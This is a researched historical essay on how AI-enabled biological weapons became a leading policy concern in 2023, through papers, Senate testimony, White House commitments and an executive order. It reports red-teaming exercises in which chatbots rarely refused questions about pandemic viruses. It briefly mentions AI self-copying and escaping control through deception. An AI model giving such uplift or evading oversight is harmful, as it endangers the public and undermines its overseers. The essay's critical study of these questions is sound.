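In June 2023, two months after the test tubes reached the White House complex, Esvelt and four colleagues published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). The paper described an hour in which non-scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Policy papers soon began to cite the experiment, which, unlike Gryphon's work for Anthropic, outsiders could read about in some detail.

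### An hour with chatbots at MIT

The participants came from a course called Safeguarding the Future and had no technical background in the life sciences. Course members with graduate training in science did not take part. The participants worked in three groups of three or four, and each group shared one computer. Each group could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models.

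Within the hour, the chatbots had given the groups the names of four viruses that specialists also consider serious pandemic threats. They had outlined how scientists produce such viruses, cited published laboratory methods, and suggested ways to get materials and make up for missing skills. The chatbots seldom refused, and one group got no refusals.

In the paper's abstract, Soice and colleagues forecast that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. But in the body, they wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to work for a deliberate pandemic, because each was either too hard to make or might not spread well enough. They attributed this mainly to gaps in the published research on pandemic viruses, and little to the chatbots'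 limits and safeguards.

The exercise had no control group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. The participants could also use search engines on their phones, which makes it hard to separate what they learned from the chatbots from what they could have looked up. They had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they had some idea of what to ask. They worked for nine to twelve person-hours in total, less than a tenth of the time Gryphon's experts worked on Anthropic's models, and did no laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations. In their methods section, they called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records or repeated prompts.

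They found that the safeguards of early 2023 did little to stop people asking about pandemics, a finding that does not depend on a control group. Their recommendations mostly follow from it. They wanted outside specialists to test every new model larger than GPT-3 before public release, and all makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They also proposed leaving the most dangerous papers out of the training data. By their preliminary estimate, removing less than 1 per cent of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk.

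### More people, or worse weapons

Later that month Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, distinguished two kinds of AI that people had tended to discuss together, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). Large language models, such as GPT-4, make existing knowledge easier to get and use, so they could increase the number of people able to cause harm. Biological design tools, which developers train on biological data such as protein sequences, help experts design new molecules and perhaps one day whole organisms. These tools could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that the most capable groups could do.

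In Sandbrink's worst case, language models help less skilled people use the design tools. He also thought biological agents might be riskier than chemical ones, because some are contagious.

He thought language models could widen access in four ways:

- They could teach. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can combine many sources, adjust an explanation to the reader and mention things the reader did not know to ask about.
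- They could help with planning. His evidence for this was the MIT exercise, and he noted that it had no control group.
- They could coach laboratory work, with tailored instructions and help when an experiment fails.
- Eventually they could run parts of the work themselves by directing laboratory robots and other software. A small group might then manage without the large, secret teams that the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had found hard to coordinate.

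Much of Sandbrink's case rests on past failures to make biological weapons. One theory is that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed because its lead scientist misunderstood a basic point about the agent he was working with, despite having a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink found that ChatGPT readily explained the point. But the cult also failed for other reasons, as Sandbrink acknowledged, and a textbook might have corrected the mistake.

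Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies comparing AI with the internet. The press was less cautious. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected headlines suggesting that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach. One, from Vox, was "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". Semafor attributed that claim to an Oxford researcher, very probably Sandbrink.

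His distinction matters for the ranking because it identified a danger specific to chatbot makers' own products. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to language models and could decide who used them and how. Design tools came from many university and company laboratories, which often let anyone download them, so no single company's safety rules could cover them all. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later count found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

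The distinction between the two has since become less clear. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expected researchers to ask AI agents their questions, and the agents to run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. That is close to the combination Sandbrink had worried about.

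### Weapons in fifth place

Neither of these papers compared biology with other dangers from AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) had come closer, and it did not put biology first on its list. It argued that developers should test their models for abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paper is fairly good evidence of what people at the leading companies thought that spring.

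"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous capabilities, in this order: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. The paper did not describe the list as a ranking, but the two examples in its abstract were cyberattacks and manipulation, and biological weapons appeared only as an example of weapons acquisition.

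The paper probably did more to make biological weapons a leading concern through its method than through its list. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own. Test results would then inform decisions about training and release. A developer using this rule has to find out whether its model could help someone start a pandemic, but doesn't have to estimate how many people want to, which nobody knows.

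This suits biology well because specialists can write questions and mark the answers, as Gryphon was already doing. A comparable exam in political strategy is harder to imagine. The rule also removes one of the main reasons for doubting the danger: very few people attempt such attacks, and most of them fail. Shevlane and colleagues remarked in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause extreme harm.

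### Where the footnotes led

That autumn, in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an anonymous blogger called 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download, and gave biological weapons as one reason.

The blogger 1a3orn judged the papers by two principles. The first, substitution, requires evidence that a model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere. The second, which the blogger called the blocker principle, requires evidence that missing information is a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons. If nearly all the difficulty lies in materials or laboratory work, even a perfect source of information removes very little of it.

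By this standard the citations were weak. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best of them, but they rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. Sandbrink had described what models might do without claiming that they already did it. The only experiment was the MIT exercise, which other policy papers also cited. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had cited it to support a claim that chatbots could provide step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. But the students had got references to published instructions, and had run out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a method.

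A second paper from Esvelt's circle, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, also lacked an internet-only group. The researchers replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that chatbots make the information easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy. 1a3orn answered that the same argument would have been grounds for condemning web search if it had been invented in 2020.

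1a3orn's post goes through the GPT-4 system card but omits the time that OpenAI's testers said they had saved over using search engines. That evidence is thin, but it bears directly on whether search engines could substitute for the model.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one of the policy paper's co-authors accepted that the criticism of the biological literature was valid. Other readers objected that the paper was about future models, and quoted a footnote in which its authors said they were not calling existing ones too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to this, but maintained that the paper's factual claims were about distant models while its recommendations were for near-term action. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit with which Esvelt also worked, argued that people in the field often hold evidence they think too dangerous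 to publish, so the public papers understate their reasons. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret information has to be exceptionally careful with the reasoning they do show, and should invite trusted opponents to examine the rest.

1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023. The reply about future models does not make that evidence stronger, but it does change what the evidence would need to show. Researchers can settle the substitution objection for any existing model by giving two groups the same task, one with the internet alone and the other with a chatbot as well, and comparing their work. Researchers later ran such trials. These trials cannot settle the objection for a model that does not exist yet, but repeating them with each new model would at least show a trend.

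1a3orn also alleged that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for much of this literature and was getting the conclusions it wanted. Smith replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research that played down AI's part in biological risk.

Good evidence remained scarce well after 2023. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a literature review by researchers at several universities and AI companies, essentially concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*.

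### What a novice could already learn

In *AI and Biorisk*, Stephanie Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, examined the AI tools available in the autumn of 2023 and found that both novices and experts could already cause biological harm without them. In 2022, more than 237,000 American school students took the Advanced Placement exam in biology, for which they learn the basics of genetic engineering and practise some of them. Over 75,000 people have taken part in iGEM, an international competition in which teams build and test living biological systems. Free videos and courses teach much of the same material.

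Batalis stressed that making a weapon takes laboratory experience as well as information, and that many of these sources teach only theory. She thought experts would gain little from a chatbot beyond speed. Novices might gain more, because a chatbot removes the need to know the right scientific terms and to choose between conflicting sources, but she found it unclear whether this gave them an advantage over searching the web. She also thought novices were unlikely to use the design tools successfully.

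An existing danger can still grow, and neither Batalis nor her figures contradicted this. Her main worry was that concentrating on AI could distract governments from older policy gaps, such as vague rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. She also wanted governments to say which attackers they had in mind. Conditions on federal research money, for instance, would not affect a lone attacker who never applies for any.

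Batalis and Sandbrink agreed that if people believe a chatbot makes a biological weapon feasible, more of them may try, and one may succeed. This effect has little to do with the quality of the chatbot's answers. 1a3orn found the argument faintly comic and asked why online videos would not have the same effect. Researchers can't settle the disagreement by experiment, because they would have to recruit people who wanted to commit mass murder. Predictions that chatbots would soon enable bioterrorism may also have contributed to the belief that chatbots make such weapons feasible.

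### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

The blocker principle leads to the objection that biosecurity specialists made most often, which concerned the practical obstacles to biological weapons. In November 2023, Semafor compared the alarm over AI to a 1995 dispute, when Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to ban bomb recipes from the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing. Congress eventually passed a narrow law, apparently to little effect. Homemade bombs had already killed hundreds by then, whereas nobody had used a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who worried about such weapons rarely mentioned the practical obstacles that biosecurity experts described to her. One of them, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that virologists could not reliably predict how a new strain would behave in a population, even for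 Covid-19.

Sandbrink was an exception. He drew several of his historical examples from a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who became the leading critic of claims like his.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the fullest recent version of her case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The programmes she has studied struggled mostly to build up tacit knowledge, fit the stages of the work together and adapt methods to their own laboratories. Yet since the 1980s, she writes, people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons.

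Her best example is a weapon that Soviet scientists designed in Russia and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant's staff received detailed instructions and samples of the agent, but still needed five years. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took a further three years of experiments, and the result differed from the original weapon. The staff were professionals with state support, and their written instructions were better than those a chatbot would be likely to give a stranger.

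Supporters of the concern reply that models can coach practical work, and Sandbrink set out how far this might go by dividing tacit knowledge into three types. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of handling a pipette. A chatbot would hardly affect it, though he thought robots might eventually reduce the need for it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of tricks that someone could write down but nobody has. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several specialities. He thought an AI assistant could supply some of the weak and communal kinds, and Gryphon's finding that models could solve common laboratory problems gives this some support.

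Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND went further than the reply in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), arguing that the danger had already grown and that it might be too late for better tests to make a difference.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the idea that coaching solves the problem. A novice can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is right, and even perfect advice is only more written information, which doesn't give anyone hands-on skill. Sandbrink treats communal knowledge as a mixture of specialities, which a model with broad knowledge might provide, but she sees it as something a team creates by working together. No single member fully has it, and it tends to vanish when the team breaks up. It is especially hard to build in secret programmes, where security measures keep members from learning from one another. New tools also require new expertise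 to solve the problems they create, as George Mason University (2024) summarised her view.

Her argument is strongest against the idea that good instructions amount to a weapon. It is weaker as a forecast, because her evidence comes from programmes that had no AI, and because the Soviet plant's difficulties included large-scale production, which would matter less for a virus that spreads by itself. The visiting designers are also an awkward example for her, since part of their work was answering questions and diagnosing faults, and a model might learn to do some of that.

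Researchers can test part of this dispute by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks, with and without a chatbot, to see how much its coaching helps. They can't ethically set up a secret team and watch it try to build a weapon over several years, so claims about teamwork and the later stages will still rest on history and indirect evidence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants more indirect evidence, and proposes that bodies such as the US National Academies of Sciences observe working scientists who use AI and record where it helps them and where they get stuck.

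## The Senate testimony of 2023

Congress began hearing about AI and biological weapons before most of these papers came out. Jason Matheny of RAND, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all raised the subject with senators between March and July 2023, but they were not all warning about the same danger.

### Matheny in March and April

Matheny had led White House policy on technology and national security before he became president of RAND. On 28 February he spoke to the House intelligence committee about two threats to national security, synthetic biology and AI, according to RAND (2023). On 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, he connected the two at a hearing of the Senate's homeland security committee.

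In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) said the United States was unprepared for new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. Only the last of his eight recommendations dealt with biology. In it, he called for more money for biosecurity and biodefence because AI might help people design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature".

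This worry differs from the one about chatbots and novices. In Sandbrink's terms, it is about the ceiling of harm, and better designs would mainly help people who can already do the laboratory work. Amodei later cited this testimony as raising "similar concerns" to his own, but the two men's concerns shared only a general subject.

Matheny also explained why AI was awkward for national security agencies. Commercial companies were developing it, mostly outside the government's security arrangements, and they employed most of the people able to assess it. He thought it also lacked the signs that normally help intelligence agencies tell harmless use from malicious use. If he was right, officials would have to rely heavily on a model's developer to tell them how dangerous it was.

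The hearing was a poor platform for concerns about biological weapons. The official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with a long quarrel over a witness. Senator Ron Johnson announced that no Republicans would attend because the chairman, Gary Peters, had refused to let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video. Peters did not mention biological weapons in his opening statement, and his first questions were about biased and opaque algorithms. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about algorithms that push content at children. The trade publication MeriTalk began its report on the hearing with bias and misuse by foreign adversaries.

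On 19 April Matheny spoke to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quoted him listing the same three dangers, with cyber weapons again first and biological weapons now second. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded overview of that testimony, Matheny (2023) said he was kept up at night by AI's use in developing cyber weapons and bioweapons against which there were no reliable defences. He thought the model involved would most likely have been stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

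### Altman's improvised threshold

Altman testified on 16 May before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Blumenthal chaired. He proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define which models those were. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do.

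Ossoff asked Altman which abilities he meant. Altman wanted to answer later in writing, but Ossoff pressed him for his opinion. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the May hearing, Altman then named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to "help create novel biological agents".

Altman's answer is weak evidence of how he ranked the risks, because he had tried not to give it. Earlier in the hearing, when Senator John Kennedy asked him for proposals, he gave a model copying itself and escaping "into the wild" as his example of a dangerous ability. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what kinds of request GPT-4 should refuse, he mentioned violence, self-harm and adult content. His opening statement did not mention biology.

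The word "novel" also made the threshold fairly high. OpenAI's testers had failed to get GPT-4 on its own to come up with new biochemical substances, so the company probably did not think its current model would meet it. Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing for future systems, not for what models could already do.

After the hearing, a reporter asked Sam Altman for an example of "scary AI". He named the design of novel pathogens first, then hacking (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*).

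The hearing was mostly about other things. Blumenthal opened it with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Towards the end he said that they had not dealt with national security, although he had attended many classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee. The Associated Press report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) led with Altman's call for government intervention. The Washington Times (2023) did report the two thresholds, and noted his reluctance.

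### Amodei's three time horizons

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his written testimony, Amodei divided the risks of AI by when he expected them:

- Short-term risks already existed or were about to. They included bias, loss of privacy, breach of copyright, factual errors and propaganda.
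- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". He also thought such progress could change the balance of power between nations.
- Long-term risks would come from systems that acted with more and more autonomy. At the extreme, such a system might threaten humanity as a whole.

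He asked the senators to focus on the medium term. He named cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and "especially biology" as fields in which people might misuse AI on a large scale. He had findings only for biology, from Anthropic's work with Gryphon, and wrote that the company suspected similar misuse might be possible in the other three fields.

He argued that some stages in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He said the models of 2023 could supply part of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. In his view, models two to three years later might supply all of it unless developers added safeguards, and many more people would then have the technical capability for a large-scale attack.

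The first two steps directly address the objection that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find. But Anthropic had not yet compared its model with a search engine, and Amodei did not explain how a model trained largely on written text could produce information found in neither textbooks nor search results. Perhaps it had combined details from scattered research papers. The senators had no way to check, though he offered them private briefings.

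For the third step he relied on the speed of AI progress in general. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together these rates imply that power grows roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or about 30- to 8,000-fold over two to three years.

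That is a very wide range, and even an exact figure would not show how many of the missing steps a model could fill. More computing power generally makes a model better, but Amodei gave no way to convert an increase in computing power into that number. His phrase "a straightforward extrapolation" fairly describes the trend in computing, but it is much less accurate for the conclusion about weapons.

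The fourth step depends on how much a lack of knowledge stops people from making biological weapons, the main point in dispute between Sandbrink and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. In his spoken statement at the July hearing, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Amodei called the scarcity of expert knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe". That allows for other obstacles, such as materials and laboratory skill, but he did not discuss them.

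He also stated the conclusion more strongly aloud than in writing. His written forecast applied only if safeguards were lacking, and it referred only to people's technical capability. In his spoken testimony, he said that AI systems might supply everything that was missing and so allow "many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". He was presumably shortening his text, but reporters quoted the spoken version.

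### What "top priority" meant

Amodei recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release. He wanted the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials to have "top priority in testing", because these threats were near and severe. Tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety, copyright and a model's ability to escape human control.

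This rule favours the middle of his three periods almost by design. Biased answers are already a problem but kill few people, while an AI system that threatens humanity would be far worse but seemed further off. The rule does not put biology above cyberattacks, because Amodei gave both the same priority. It also leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, which is the consideration that counts most against biology. Shevlane and colleagues had left it out of their method too.

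He wrote that there was "a real possibility" that holding companies like his to strict testing standards would substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary. He also warned that safeguards at responsible companies would not be enough, because someone could steal a model, build one, or adapt a powerful one that its developer had released for anyone to download. His first recommendation was therefore to secure the whole supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the servers that store finished models.

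### Biology as practice

Amodei gave another, less noticed reason for starting with nearer dangers. He thought the long-term risks were at least potentially real, but too abstract and distant for policymakers to deal with easily. He wrote that it might be best to approach them indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them".

His recommendations suggest how this could work. To control the biological risk, a government would need tests that reveal what a model can do, specialists to run them, checkpoints during training, secure storage for the model and the authority to stop a release. It would need much the same things to deal with a model that might escape human control. Agencies that had already tested models for biological risk would have staff and procedures in place when this harder problem arrived.

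So a person who thinks loss of control is the worst danger still has a reason to start with biology. This makes the ranking harder to overturn with evidence. If trials showed that chatbots gave would-be attackers very little help, the direct case for putting biology first would no longer hold, but the tests might still be worth running as practice.

The argument also applies to threats other than biology, though. Cyberattacks would provide even more practice, because they happen all the time and developers can see whether their safeguards worked. Some of the practice also would not carry over. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions, or watching for users who ask them, helps when only the user has bad intentions, but much less when the model itself is pursuing a harmful goal.

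This does not mean Amodei was using biology as a pretext. He called the threat grave and devoted most of his testimony about AI's dangers to it. But he left the practice argument out of his spoken statement, and neither Bloomberg nor Reuters mentioned that argument in their reports on the hearing.

### How much room Bengio and Russell gave it

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, set out three main ways AI could cause major harm: people could use it as a weapon, it could fail by accident, or humans could lose control of it. He gave biological weapons as an example of the first, along with chemical weapons, computer viruses and disinformation. He also linked them to loss of control, which was plainly his larger concern, by imagining an autonomous system that got unwitting people to help it make a pathogen. In his summary he stressed that no advanced AI system was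 demonstrably safe against loss of control.

His testimony also shows how quickly that summer's research reached Congress. He linked to Sandbrink's paper, the drug-discovery exercise of 2022 and the MIT classroom exercise, which was less than two months old. He described the MIT exercise as a case of non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into giving advice on designing "pandemic-grade pathogens". This overstated the result, because the students had learned about known viruses and published methods, not how to design new viruses.

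Bengio's post about his appearance, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, has a subtitle about threats to democracy, society and national security. When senators asked about countermeasures, he wanted specialists in biological and chemical weapons to work with AI researchers, but his stated purpose was to defend humanity against a rogue AI.

Russell mentioned biological weapons in a single clause of his spoken statement. He wanted regulators to force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules by doing anything from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build such weapons. He said most of his work over the past decade had been on keeping control of machines more powerful than people. Of the three witnesses, only Amodei made biology his main subject.

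### What the senators and reporters picked up

Blumenthal's concerns had changed a good deal since the spring. He had asked about children in March and worried most about jobs in May. In July he opened by saying that people kept telling him AI was "scary", and that their attention was held by the idea of a machine out of control, perhaps creating pandemic viruses. He warned that the worst biological dangers might be two years away or less, whereas Amodei had said two to three years. But he also called job losses potentially one of the worst nightmares.

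Even so, his first question was about elections. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. None of the four asked about biological weapons in the first round.

Blumenthal returned to the subject in the second round, describing a superhuman AI that might decide on its own to develop a pandemic virus, choose the next president or poison Washington's water. Amodei had warned about people misusing a model. In his reply, he again separated misuse from autonomy, repeating that the biological risks were likely in two to three years and that truly autonomous models would probably take longer, though perhaps not much longer.

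On national security, Hawley asked where manufacturers made their chips and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei replied that new chip factories in the United States might take five to seven years, and repeated his forecast that some "very scary applications" of AI were only two to three years away.

News coverage gave a different impression of the hearing. Fox News began with the possibility that AI would soon enable biological attacks. The Washington Times began with the spread of bioweapons to "irresponsible actors", though it also explained that Amodei expected the threat to humanity's existence to come later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentioned biological weapons specifically in its text.

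A Reuters report, published by TRT World as *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI that could cause human extinction* (2023), made the strongest claim, stating that senators of both parties had focused on the possibility of a biological attack. But the focus on biology came from Amodei. The report quoted Blumenthal on human extinction and the need for laws, and Hawley on making AI good for Americans.

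Not everyone focused on biology after the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the witnesses and senators for discussing existential risks. Biology probably made the better headline because Amodei, unlike the other witnesses, had offered a study, a date and an enemy readers could picture.

### What the testimony could have caused

White House officials had known about the danger for months before the July hearing, so the hearing does not explain their interest. They had seen the box of test tubes in April, and Anthropic had already briefed officials and research institutes on its biology results. Seven AI companies had announced their voluntary commitments to the White House four days before the hearing, and Amodei referred to those commitments in his testimony.

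The hearing made the forecast public. Amodei gave it under oath a day before Anthropic published its own account of the testing, and press coverage reached people who would not have read a company's post on red-teaming. The hearing may have made the biological provisions of Biden's executive order that October easier to defend, but the White House had its own sources by then, and nothing in the hearing shows that the senators' reaction shaped the order. Blumenthal wanted enforceable laws and called the companies' commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", but he was criticizing the commitments as a whole.

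The Senate returned to the subject in December 2023, when Schumer's forum took up "doomsday scenarios". In a statement to senators, Casagrande acknowledged that the testing had not shown whether a model was a better source than a search engine. Amodei's testimony had not included this caveat, and Biden had signed the executive order more than a month before the forum.

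## The White House commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley summit

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Michigan Public, 2023). Each company had previously decided for itself which dangers to test for, but all seven now accepted the same list, and its first item included biological weapons.

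### What the seven companies promised to test

The text of the agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised to red-team their models with the help of independent experts. They would give "significant attention" to five subjects, in this order:

- Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways an AI system could make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use weapons.
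- Cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which can also help defenders.
- The effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment.
- A model's ability to copy itself.
- Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Weapons came first and bias last in the July list, though nothing in the text makes this order a ranking. All five subjects had appeared four months earlier in OpenAI's list of twelve GPT-4 risks, where weapons were fifth, behind bias. Disinformation, privacy, economic effects and overreliance were on OpenAI's list but not the July one. The overlap between the lists suggests that the companies' existing tests supplied much of the July list's content.

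None of the other seven commitments mentions biology, whereas the companies promised to report their models' effects on fairness and to prioritize research on bias and privacy. But officials repeatedly emphasized biosecurity and cybersecurity when they explained the deal. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, quotes a White House fact sheet that called the two examples of "the most significant sources of AI risks".

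The red-teaming promise covered only major releases of new models that were more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it required no further tests of existing chatbots. The document sets no penalty for breaking a promise, and the companies meant the commitments to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed up in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

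### Who wrote the list

The companies helped write their own commitments. In May 2023 the White House called in Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and told them to return in a month with ideas for rules. The office of Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, then worked with the companies on a document they might accept. This account comes from *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile of Reed.

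It is unclear who put biology in the first item. It was probably not Reed, who told his interviewer that voice cloning kept him up at night and that, although the White House worried about homemade biological weapons, "we're just as worried about what scammers can do." The experts he had invited to the White House that spring, from the Center for Humane Technology, had warned him about hacking and imitated voices.

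Anthropic is a more likely source, because Gryphon had been testing Anthropic's models since February and the company had briefed officials on the results. OpenAI also had its own findings on weapons. Some officials had seen the box of test tubes in April and may have raised the subject. That month, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. So officials had heard about the first two items on the list well before the companies came back with their ideas.

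By that summer the idea had reached the cabinet. When its members tried ChatGPT at a meeting, one of them asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do.

### The definition in the executive order

Reed also led the work on Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long and covers many subjects, including immigration, civil rights and consumer protection. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs before national security. The main provisions on biology are in section 4, on safety and security.

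Many of the order's safety rules depended on a new term, "dual-use foundation model". It meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was trained on broad data, generally without human-labelled examples, and was useful for many kinds of task. The model also had to be very good at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it became very good at them.

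The order gave three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The first closely resembles what OpenAI had concluded seven months earlier from its tests of GPT-4, that the model would most help people without scientific training. That conclusion rested on thin evidence, but it was now part of a federal definition.

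A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The definition was based on the model's underlying ability, which Gryphon's tests for Anthropic also measured.

### What companies had to report

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing such a model. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft and how it performed in red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidelines for the tests.

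Until those guidelines existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on four subjects: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software weaknesses, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-copying. The drafters very probably worked from the July commitments, which list the same four subjects in the same order. The drafters left out bias and limited the weapons item to biology, dropping chemical and radiological risks.

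In just over three months, a list of voluntary commitments had become the basis of a limited legal duty. Companies had to hand over the results of tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested its model for biological risk had nothing to report on the subject.

### A threshold a thousand times lower

The Commerce Department was to decide which models the reporting rules in Biden's order covered. Until it did, the rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

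The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have been at ten times its threshold, while a chatbot trained with the same amount would have been at a hundredth of the general threshold.

The order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Real training is slower because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, but reaching the general threshold would still take a thousand times as long.

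The order does not explain why the threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. The likely reason is that specialised models need much less computing power than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. The lower threshold was aimed at what Sandbrink called biological design tools. These hardly fit the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a model trained mainly on genetic sequences is not trained on broad data, as the definition requires.

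The order thus covered both fears people had voiced that year, about novices using chatbots and experts working from better designs. Matheny had described the second to senators in March, and his institute, RAND, contributed to the order's text. A critical letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Neither account shows who wrote the biological threshold. Others also contributed to the order, including Barack Obama, who contacted AI company leaders, campaigners and academics, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*.

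### Biology beside cyberattacks in the order

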